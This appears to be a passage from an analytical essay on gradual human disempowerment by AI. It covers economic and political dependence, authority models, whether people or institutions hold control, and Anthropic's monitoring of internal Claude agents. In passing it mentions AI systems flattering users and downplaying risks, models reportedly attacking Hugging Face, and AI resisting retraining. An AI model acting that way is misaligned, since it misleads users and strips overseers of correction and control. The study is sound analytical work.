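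If AI did the work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer need people for it. Deliberate steering would also weaken, since a strike doesn't threaten a company that can operate without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this doesn't require any AI system to scheme or grab power. It would be enough for individuals and institutions to follow their immediate incentives.

**The economy.** A person can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for pay, and because she has money, mostly from her own work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output and that about 60% of output goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and they would lose influence as consumers as well as employees.

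Firms would have reasons besides competition to replace people with AI. They can copy an AI system cheaply, whereas a person takes years to train, and employment law and payroll taxes apply only to human workers. People may also stop learning a job that they expect AI to do soon, which leaves employers with even fewer alternatives to AI.

In the milder outcome, *relative disempowerment*, people may grow richer through investments or state benefits while their share of spending and decisions shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford what they need to live.

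Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too, which limited the harm they could do. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, a harmful ideology might outlast its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and this material ended up in later models' training data. Models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and the persona has lasted partly because AI systems reproduce it so easily.

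Rulers have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would have fewer reasons to do what its citizens want. Elections might continue but have less effect on what the government does.

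The closest existing comparison is with *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. These governments still need people to serve in the army and the police, but AI could remove that dependence.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these systems would keep each other in check, for example by voters getting the government to regulate companies that stopped serving people. The first is that the influence these systems have on each other can also be harmful. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that grow rich from AI could do the same.

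A second reason is that repairing one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a comfortable income. This prevents poverty, but it makes citizens depend on the government for income when the government no longer depends on taxing their work. Likewise, a government with the power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would have more power over what they read and believe.

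Finally, the incentive to replace people exists in all three systems. A ministry meant to restrain AI-run companies will itself be under pressure to use AI, because its work will otherwise be slower and more expensive, and because rival countries may use AI regardless.

The argument's weakest claim may be about how much being needed protects people. Slave-owners depended heavily on the people they enslaved and treated them terribly. Being needed seems to help people mainly when they can refuse to cooperate. And many governments pay pensions to people whose labour they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote and have relatives who work, and that no government has yet faced a population in which almost nobody's work mattered.

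So the argument explains how people could lose influence but doesn't establish that they would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also cautions that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily produce disempowerment. Estimates of the danger are still personal judgements. In the 2021 comments, Critch gave at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through a race between cultures to give up control, and at most about 3% for a world takeover by a single power. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction.

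### What firms use AI for

Most businesses in the United States do not yet report using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used it from December 2025 to May 2026. The figure was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more.

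Use has grown since then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The odds that a firm uses AI rose by a factor of about 1.56 in less than eleven months. This factor is not the *r* in the growth model, because it reflects firms starting to use AI, which the model rules out, and it counts firms that use AI for anything, however minor.

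Changes in the survey make longer comparisons difficult. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking whether they used AI in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts the share of the largest firms using AI at around 12% under the old wording in September 2025 and around 30% under the new wording in February 2026. Much of that increase probably comes from the broader question. By October 2026, the share had reached about 40%. Later that month, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The first two results under this wording, 24.2% and 25.0% of all firms, are close to the last result under the previous wording.

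Other surveys find much higher use but also suggest that it is often light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. AI was considerably weaker for much of that period than it is now, so this is poor evidence about its future effects. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the following three years, far less than the replacement of workers in the Production Web scenario.

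A Goldman Sachs survey from August 2026 comes a little closer to measuring delegation. It covered 2,473 small businesses whose owners had been through the bank's training programme, so they aren't typical of small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 18% of these users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The share of users who relied on it for financial analysis and business planning had risen from 18% in 2024 to 42%. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), which also covers the survey, reports that 18% of users had adopted agentic AI, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

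A business owner who uses AI may still keep control, by ignoring a chatbot's advice on a business plan or closely watching an agent that reorders stock. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money they spend unsupervised, neither of which can be worked out from adoption figures. Even these measures would miss the directors in the opening case, who formally make every decision themselves.

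### Attempts to test the argument

Labour's share of income is the most familiar measure of how much an economy depends on workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable in the United States for over a century. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), using a different data series, finds that it has fallen by about 19% from its peak in 1960. The paper attributes this fall to globalisation, earlier automation and the growth of dominant firms. The decline could mean that dependence on workers was already weakening, but we can't infer from it how much further AI will weaken it.

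A falling labour share needn't make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered the share would raise wages. This result assumes competitive markets and might not hold if the share fell because a few companies had gained the power to set prices. It doesn't contradict the argument about influence, because people can lose relative power while getting richer.

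*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents one of several mathematical models of how people might come to depend on AI. In the model, people lose skill in proportion to how much they delegate, and they delegate more when AI is better than they are or when others are delegating. A population that does everything for itself can recover from a little delegation as long as AI falls short of full human capability, but once AI exceeds that level, a little delegation leads to more. This is one reason dependence might come on suddenly, but only if skills decay as the model assumes.

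*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that an institution loses 8% of its capacity each year after it delegates decisions to AI. At that rate, a ministry would lose half its capacity in a little over eight years and seven eighths in 25. The paper describes 8% as conservative, but the studies it cites measure different things. One found that people's accuracy in correcting AI decisions fell by 10–15% a month, which would compound to a loss of over 70% in a year. Others concern outsourcing in manufacturing and the privatisation of government services. The model is useful for working out what follows from a given rate of decay, but the 8% figure is not a measurement of what happens to ministries that rely on AI.

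Disempowerment is also hard to test for without an agreed definition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a definition for a single person with an AI adviser. Disempowerment is how well the person could have achieved their original goals without the adviser, minus how well they can expect to achieve those goals as they now behave. In the paper's model, people can lose power as the adviser's influence grows, even if their goals never change. The ministers in the opening case are in much the same position, but applying the definition to them would require estimating how well they would have governed without AI.

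*Who's in Charge?*, the study of AI conversations mentioned earlier, comes closer to a direct test because it uses real-life data. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for exchanges that could lead to situational disempowerment. Severe cases of the most common form, a distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The study couldn't establish why, and the kind of users who submit ratings may have changed.

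These results concern individuals, and mostly what *could* have happened to them, since the researchers rarely saw what people did afterwards. They don't show whether companies or governments are becoming harder for people to steer. The study suggests one way AI systems could gain influence over people without seeking it. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Developers often train assistants on human feedback, so they could end up encouraging the behaviour behind such conversations.

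## Whether AI systems, institutions or people hold the control

If institutions come to depend on AI in this way, it may not be obvious who is in charge of them. Suppose a national railway closes forty small stations. An AI system drew up the timetable that leaves them out, and the railway's directors approved it unchanged. The government owns the railway, and the transport minister could have stopped the closures but didn't. Railways in neighbouring countries are closing small stations too, because coach companies have taken most of their passengers.

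One could say that the AI system closed the stations, because it wrote the timetable. One could also say that the railway did, as an organisation with its own aims, or that the directors and the minister did, because they made the final decision. Or perhaps nobody did, and the stations closed because of competition that no one controls. The same four answers are possible for a whole society that runs on AI, and only the first puts AI systems in control.

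### Formal and real authority

Long before AI, the people with the right to make a decision did not always control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. A country's president has real authority over only a few of the decisions that the executive branch makes.

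On this account, information separates the two. In the model, a *principal* has the formal authority to choose a project, and an *agent* looks for projects and recommends one. "Agent" here has its economic meaning, someone who acts on another's behalf, so "adviser" is less confusing. The projects look identical to anyone who hasn't investigated them, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly.

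The principal investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability *E*. The adviser does the same with probability *e*. Each of them learns either everything or nothing, which leaves three possibilities:

- With probability *E*, the principal knows what the projects are worth and chooses its favourite, whatever the adviser recommends.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the adviser knows. The principal accepts the recommendation, because it expects this to be better than having no project.
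- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither of them knows, and no project goes ahead.

The adviser has real authority in the second of these. Suppose the railway's AI system is well informed 90% of the time, so *e* is 0.9, and the directors know a lot about timetables, so *E* is 0.6. The system's choice then prevails with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the network becomes so complicated that *E* falls to 0.05, the probability rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The directors' formal authority does not change, since they can still reject any timetable, but they now make an informed choice of their own only one time in twenty.

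This example keeps *e* fixed for simplicity. In the model, an adviser who is less likely to be overruled has more reason to investigate, so *e* would rise as *E* fell. If *e* rose to 0.95, the adviser's choice would prevail about 90% of the time. An AI system might not respond to incentives as a human adviser does, but its developer might put more work into a product whose recommendations customers nearly always accept.

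The model also explains why sensible directors might let *E* fall. A principal who knows what the projects are worth gets the full value of its favourite, *B*. One who relies on the adviser gets *αeB* on average, where *α* measures how good the adviser's favourite is for the principal. Knowing is therefore worth (1 − *αe*)*B*. If *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.5, that is 0.55*B*, which may justify a lot of work studying the projects. If a better system raises both to 0.99, it is only about 0.02*B*. Directors therefore have less reason to check the work of a more capable and trustworthy adviser, which gives that adviser more real authority.

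Overload and urgency have a similar effect. A principal who supervises many subordinates has less time for each. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal facing a short deadline will investigate only briefly, or not at all if the adviser is trustworthy enough. AI could easily worsen both problems by producing more proposals than people can read and by making it a disadvantage to wait for someone to read them.

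A superior who approves everything may still have control. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from restraint, where a superior knows of a better option but accepts the subordinate's choice to avoid discouraging initiative, and steps in only when it matters. Two ministers may both sign a budget, but one who understands it and lets its small faults pass is in a different position from one who can't tell whether it has any.

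The number of rejected recommendations is a poor measure of who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that a subordinate may not bother to propose a project that the superior would reject. If a railway's directors never rejected the timetables its AI system proposed, that might be because the system predicted their reactions and proposed only what they wanted, or because they didn't understand the timetables.

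The paper also suggests looking at whom people try to influence. If villagers who want to keep their station write to the directors, they presumably believe that the directors decide. If they hire a consultant who knows which passenger data the AI system uses, they probably believe that the system does.

### Influence and opposed interests

An adviser can have a great deal of real authority without harming the principal. In a simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, only two projects are worth considering, and each party gains from just one of them. The congruence parameter *α* is the probability that both gain from the same one. The principal's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of investigating, is (*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*)*B*.

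If the directors and the AI system always favour the same timetable, so that *α* is 1, the fall in *E* from 0.6 to 0.05 reduces the directors' expected benefit from 0.96*B* to about 0.91*B*, because it is now more likely that nobody is informed. If *α* is 0.5, the benefit falls from 0.78*B* to about 0.48*B*, and if *α* is 0.1, from about 0.64*B* to 0.14*B*. The system's real authority rises from 0.36 to 0.855 in all three cases. The fact that an AI system nearly always decides the outcome is therefore very weak evidence about whether people are getting what they want.

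The directors may not know what *α* is. An uninformed principal who can't verify the adviser's claims never finds out whether the recommended project was also the principal's own favourite. Directors who check one timetable in twenty could estimate *α* over the years, but the estimate would go out of date whenever the developer changed the system.

Formal authority has some value even to an uninformed principal. The basic model assumes that the adviser's preferred project never leaves the principal worse off than having no project. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would do real harm, the principal could refuse to approve any until the adviser produced verifiable evidence that its proposal wasn't one of them. A finance minister who couldn't judge a whole budget might still demand proof that it wouldn't bankrupt the pension fund. This protects only against dangers the minister thinks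 to ask about, and only if the ministry can check the proof without relying on the AI system that advised on the budget.

Congruence also depends on whose interests we compare. A timetable could be exactly what the directors want but terrible for the villages. If organisations can have interests of their own, it could also suit the railway better than it suits any of the directors.

### Organisations as agents

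Many philosophers think that institutions can be agents. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes companies, courts and states as *group agents*, meaning organised collectives that pursue goals in their own right. List argues that social scientists can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and he takes this as evidence that they really are agents. He applies the same reasoning to AI systems.

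In discussing formal results about group decisions, List notes that an organisation can also reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose the railway closes a station only if the line loses money, buses could replace the trains, and the land would sell. Each of the three directors doubts a different claim and accepts the other two, so all three think the station should stay open. If the board votes on the claims separately, each passes two to one, and the station closes. If the railway decides most things this way, it may pursue a policy for years that no director would have chosen.

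Some failures also seem to be the fault of an organisation more than of anyone in it. List recounts Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible at every level, but the legal proceedings did not assign anyone an appropriate share of responsibility. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have filled this gap in responsibility.

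Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. Someone who preferred this kind of account might say that the railway's policy is just what its directors and staff do together. Even if "the railway" is shorthand for these people, we still need to explain how the directors could end up with a policy that none of them wanted.

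Many collectives aren't group agents. List excludes pedestrians who happen to be on a street, and also workers on strike, who cooperate but remain separate agents. The railways and coach companies that compete for the same passengers are even less like a single agent. So if competition between them closed the stations, it may be that nobody held the control.

Group agents, such as companies and states, could hold control instead of individual people or AI systems. List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If so, people have lived with powerful artificial agents for centuries, and a world in which companies and states used AI to pursue their own aims would have much in common with the present one.

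However, AI could change what group agents consist of. People *constitute* a group agent, so it can't act unless some of them act. By contrast, List says, people typically only cause an AI system to exist, and once running it may need little or no human input. Suppose that over thirty years the railway replaces its planners, lawyers, managers and eventually most of its board with AI systems, while its policies continue as before. We could still say that the railway is in charge, just as we would if it had replaced all its staff with other people. But we could also say that AI systems now run the railway, because it consists of little else. List expects the boundaries between biological, electronic and social agents to become more blurred.

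### Whether the people in charge keep their power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, the AI researcher Tom Davidson suggests that the people at the top might never let things get that far. He argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or leave power concentrated among a few people. In the second case, most people would lose their influence, but the owners of capital, business leaders and senior officials would have more than ever.

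If AI did all the work, people would stop earning wages, but Davidson points out that AI systems might not earn any either. In that case, all income would go to the people who own capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among a growing number of copies might push their pay down until it barely covered the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. As long as people had most of the money, they would have most of the influence over what companies produced, including films, news and other culture.

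Davidson makes a similar argument about politics. He expects a few countries and AI companies to dominate, controlled by perhaps a few dozen people. Like Shulman, he thinks that if alignment is solved, truthful AI advisers would warn this small group in time. Its members also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. Davidson finds it hard to see concretely how competition could disempower the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies. He guesses that everyone being disempowered even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe due to misalignment.

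Davidson takes one other possibility more seriously, in which AI systems don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned. For example, they might flatter their users and play down long-term risks because customers prefer products that do. He doubts that this would last, since people would also have millions of AI systems working on alignment, but he doesn't rule it out.

Jan Kulveit, first author of the paper Davidson was criticising, replied in the comments that he saw no reason to expect formal power to keep translating into real power. His example was the British monarchy. Officials still do many things in the King's name, and His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The monarch originally had considerable say over these taxes and could spend the money, but now has practically no say over them.

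Kulveit also rejected the idea that a few dozen people control the major states and companies. In his view, the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the organisation, and each organisation will align its AI systems with its own interests rather than its leader's. If a government's AI systems serve the state in general, no human will have real power, and people will only rubber-stamp decisions. If the systems serve a particular person, such as the president, a republic will become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

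Davidson asked in return what would make a government's AI systems serve the state rather than its leaders, and why the leaders wouldn't notice and change the systems' aims. One possible answer is that other people would, for good reasons, prevent leaders from making that change. Citizens who fear a dictator will want the government's AI systems to refuse a president's unlawful orders and resist the president's attempts to retrain them. Every such safeguard also takes away some of the real authority that Davidson expects leaders to keep.

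Davidson also asked why a system aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people. It might, and then the loss of human control could be fairly benign. But states have often been willing to sacrifice their citizens' interests for the state's survival or prestige, so the outcome would depend largely on which of the state's goals the system served.

The monarchy is weaker evidence than it first appears. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. The English executed Charles I and overthrew James II, the French executed Louis XVI, and later British monarchs gave up their remaining power because they could see that they might otherwise be overthrown. The parallel for AI would be systems that overthrow some governments by force while others surrender peacefully, which is close to an ordinary takeover. The objection seems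 right about how monarchs lost power, but the example still shows that formal authority can survive for centuries without real authority. It doesn't show that humans can lose power to something non-human, since the monarchs lost theirs to parliaments and ministers.

One of Kulveit's co-authors described a quieter way for leaders to lose power. A leader might accept a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI is free to do anything. As more leaders accept such deals, the others find it harder to refuse, because they need power now to have any later. Davidson thought this story assumed misalignment, since the leader could hand power to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author disagreed, because a leader may have to choose between short-term and long-term goals even if his AI represents him faithfully.

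Much of this disagreement concerns whose interests the AI systems would share. If they share the interests of the people in charge, as when *α* is 1 in the model, those people can accept every recommendation and still get what they want, and Davidson's conclusion follows fairly easily. If the systems share the organisations' interests, leaders who stop checking the recommendations will gradually lose control of their organisations, as Kulveit expects. The AI systems' own aims don't prevail in either outcome, so a critic could describe Davidson's future as rule by a few people and Kulveit's as rule by institutions, and deny that either is an AI takeover.

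### Tests for who holds control

The four answers about the railway differ on what would have kept the stations open. We can test them by imagining one change at a time, leaving the rest as it was, and asking whether the outcome would have been different.

| What we change | What it suggests if the stations would then have stayed open |
|---|---|
| What the AI system aims at | The AI system had some control over the closures |
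| What the directors and the minister want | The people in charge had some control |
| The railway's rules and targets, but not its people or its AI system | The railway as an institution had some control |
| Only the competition from coach companies | Nobody had control, if none of the other changes would have mattered |

Replacing AI systems, institutions or people is often easier than changing their goals, and can be just as informative. If the railway could switch to a rival developer's system and get much the same timetable, the particular system it used had little to do with the closures. If new directors with very different views would soon have approved the same closures, the old directors made little difference. These tests give a clear result for the British monarchy, since a new monarch with different opinions changes very few government decisions, while a new government changes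 many.

The tests can mislead when there is more than one sufficient cause. For example, the AI system's output and the directors' decision may both have been to close the stations, when either would have been enough to close them. Changing only one would then make no difference, and we might wrongly conclude that nobody had control, so we also need to test changing both at once.

Changing what the AI system aims at is a better test of control than removing it. Without the system, the railway might have no timetable, but the same would happen if it lost its electricity, and nobody thinks electricity runs the railway. Removing the system would show only that the railway depends on it.

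Who holds control also depends on which outcome we ask about. In the opening case, a single ministry's budget would be different if its AI system had different aims, because officials would sign whatever budget it produced. The budget would also be different if the minister asked for something else, because the system does as it is told. So both have some control over the budget, but neither has much control over the direction of society, where control is spread across many institutions.

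If all the AI systems in the opening case acquired a shared aim, society would probably start to move towards it, and few people would be able to tell. If all the ministers and directors in every country agreed on a new aim, society would also change course, because the systems would help them. Neither group currently controls society's direction, but either could if its members acted together. The ministers and directors would first have to reach an agreement, while the AI systems might need only an update if most of them ran on a few companies' models. In that case, control might also end up with those companies.

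### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

The tests can also help assess a real claim about delegation. In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, according to Anthropic's September figures, Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

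"Leads" is a level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Anthropic uses to rate its work and which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" if it does large chunks of the work under close human direction, and "leads" if it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, but none that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

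The estimate comes from internal work records, including Slack messages, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. If Claude tends to overrate the share of a task that AI did, the figure is too high. A constant error would distort the increase less than the figure itself, but a newer model might rate differently.

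Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that Claude controls a quarter of Anthropic's research. When Claude leads a task, a person has still written the prompt, and if that person had asked for something else, Claude would presumably have done that instead. People therefore control which tasks it does. A rival's model of similar ability would probably have received much the same tasks.

It is harder to tell who controls how the tasks turn out. We would need to know whether the supervisor would have noticed if Claude had been aiming at something else, which is roughly what *E* measures in the railway example. The index doesn't measure this, so two companies could both report that AI leads 26% of their research even if supervisors at one understand most of the results and supervisors at the other approve nearly everything unread.

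Supervisors seem to be overloaded. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much as before in the second quarter of 2026, and that human review had become the bottleneck. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that people see about one in every one or two million through this route. People also see some of the agents' work during ordinary supervision, but the figures don't show how much.

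The low rate of blocked decisions, like a low rate of rejected timetables, is ambiguous. The agents may rarely try anything they shouldn't, or the monitor may often miss it when they do. To find out more, one could plant flawed results and harmful actions and count how many the supervisors and the monitor catch. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', which might let them run such a test.

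Controlling individual tasks is also different from controlling the trend towards automation. If Anthropic had other leaders, its AI systems might still be taking over more of its research, since OpenAI is trying to automate research too. The events of September 2026 come close to testing whether the trend continues when company leaders want it to slow. Ghaffary reports that the heads of both companies had called for slower AI development, though they disagreed about how to achieve it. OpenAI had also paused some training after its models attacked Hugging Face, so company leaders can evidently stop some of the work for a while. If they sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and it doesn't, that would be evidence that they lack control over its pace, but not that Claude or any other AI system has it.

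## Whether control that people hand over has been taken

Anthropic chose to let Claude lead more of its research, and the ministries and firms in the opening case also chose their AI systems. If people gave control away willingly, it seems odd to say that AI systems took it, even if those systems end up in charge. But people can agree to something under pressure or without seeing where it will lead, and they can't get out of some agreements once they have made them.

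### The coach and the willing team

Bales takes the example of a basketball coach from the philosopher Amy Allen. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent to that power and the coach uses it for their good.

Another condition is that the players can quit, which is easy to overlook because real teams nearly always allow it. If the players had joined willingly and the coach served them well, but none of them could ever leave or have the coach replaced, it would be much harder to say that the coach's power left their own power intact.

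The opening case meets some of these conditions better than others. The directors and ministers agreed to use the systems, and the advice may have been excellent, but they can no longer do without it. They had agreed only to take advice they could reject, and nobody asked whether they wanted institutions whose staff couldn't work without it.

Most of the people affected didn't agree to anything. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people may settle by mutual agreement whatever concerns only themselves, but that someone acting for another is not free to do as he likes on the pretext that the other's affairs are his own. Mill had husbands and fathers in mind, but ministers also act for others. Voters chose the ministers and so gave them some authority to delegate, though it is doubtful that this includes delegating in a way later voters can't undo.

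### Two firms that would rather not delegate

Voluntary choices can also add up to a result that nobody chose. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could lose control this way, by granting AI systems more and more power.

Suppose two firms share a market worth 10 units of profit a year. They get 5 each if both keep their human managers or if both delegate to AI. If only one delegates, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each firm's owners also place a value of 2 units on being able to run it themselves. The numbers are invented. The table lists Firm A's total first.

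| | Firm B keeps its managers | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its managers** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Firm A delegates** | 9, 3 | 5, 5 |

Firm A does better by delegating, whether or not Firm B delegates. It gets 9 instead of 7 if B keeps its managers, and 5 instead of 3 if B delegates. The same is true of Firm B, so both delegate and get 5, although each would get 7 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

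Each firm agreed to delegate, but not to the overall result. Neither firm ever had a choice between 7 and 5. Once its rival had delegated, a firm could choose only between 3 and 5, and it chose 5.

Agreement under such pressure still counts, because nobody is threatening these firms the way a robber threatens someone into giving up a wallet. Mill thought that people who lose out in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination have no right to be spared the loss, unless their rivals used fraud, treachery or force. If he was right, each firm's contract with its AI supplier is valid, and neither firm has wronged the other. That seems correct, but these contracts don't commit everybody else to an economy that AI runs.

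The contracts are also poor evidence that the firms like the result. Suppose AI also cuts costs, so any firm that delegates earns an extra *g*. Delegating is then better by 2 + *g* whatever the other firm does, so both delegate and earn 5 + *g*. If *g* is 1, they get 6 and still wish that neither had delegated. If *g* is 3, they get 8 and are glad that both did. The firms delegate in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell from their behaviour whether competition had trapped them or AI had made them better off.

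Both firms might keep their managers if they face the same choice every year. Each could promise to keep its managers as long as the other does, and to delegate permanently otherwise. A firm that breaks this agreement gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If the firm values each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, its later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which at least cancels the first-year gain when *d* is at least one half. Davidson has this sort of repeated game in mind when he expects the few people who lead the main states and AI companies to coordinate. But the threat would not deter a firm that could bankrupt its rival with a year's head start. With thousands of firms, it would also be hard to tell who had broken the agreement.

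If the firms could make such an agreement, they could also decide together to delegate, and would then have consented to the overall result. A country could consent in a similar way through a referendum.

### The case for handing over

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He thinks that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could be much better in these respects. He compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He cares whether the decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. If AI more reliably makes such decisions, handing decisions over could increase people's "effective control", and refusing could be a grave mistake.

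The phrase makes sense if control means reliably getting what one wants, as Chin and his co-authors define it. A city that has tried for decades to end its traffic jams, and succeeds only after letting AI run the signals, has gained control of its traffic. But under the same definition, the city must also be able to change its goals. If residents later decide they want quiet streets more than fast ones, and the signals keep favouring fast traffic, the city has lost some of the control it gained.

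Davidson can accept this. He suggests that many problems of oversight could disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests, and such systems could pass on people's changing wishes. He could also fairly say that he doesn't recommend the opening case, since most people in it dislike where society is going.

He also thinks people can deal with many of the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, because by then they will understand the problems better and have powerful AI to help. That is a good reason to hand over decisions one at a time and see what happens, as long as people can take them back. If they can't, they might discover a problem only when it is too late to act on it.

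### Well served but unable to leave

Philip Pettit, whose view of unused power Bales follows, thinks you are unfree if someone could interfere with you arbitrarily, even if they never do. Interference is arbitrary when the person interfering doesn't have to respect your interests or opinions. Democratic laws interfere with people, but Pettit thinks they needn't dominate anyone, provided citizens can effectively contest them.

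Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to a superintelligent AI that cares about people. He argues that it would still dominate them, as even kind owners dominate their pets. He considers the reply that the AI might only carry out what people had decided, like an executive that obeys a legislature. He answers that people would still depend on the AI's willingness to keep listening. Governments have to listen because citizens can ultimately overthrow them, but people couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

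Sparrow requires that the AI be unable to act against people's interests, and he doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with such a limit. A guarantee that the AI would never *want* to harm people wouldn't satisfy him. Making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

This argument applies only partly to the opening case, where the systems wouldn't resist if people switched them off. People keep relying on them because it would be hard to manage without them.

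Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery is more useful here because it doesn't depend on how powerful the master is. Mill thought that others should usually leave people's voluntary choices alone, partly because what someone chooses is probably desirable, or at least bearable, to that person. When people stay in an arrangement they could leave, that is further evidence that it suits them. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later choices, so his remaining a slave is no evidence that slavery suits him. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free".

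The same reasoning about evidence applies to handing over control. If a country can take its courts back from AI and repeatedly decides not to, this is a fairly good sign that the courts serve it well. AI's continued control is no longer such a sign once the country can't take them back. The courts may be just as good, but people have lost one of their best ways of finding out.

Handing government to AI isn't slavery, since people might keep most of their everyday freedoms. Mill acknowledged that life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom, but he thought they should have some liberty to withdraw from almost any agreement that isn't about money. He also reported Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements to provide personal services should bind people only for a limited time. A government could similarly let its AI contracts expire every few years unless the legislature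 renewed them.

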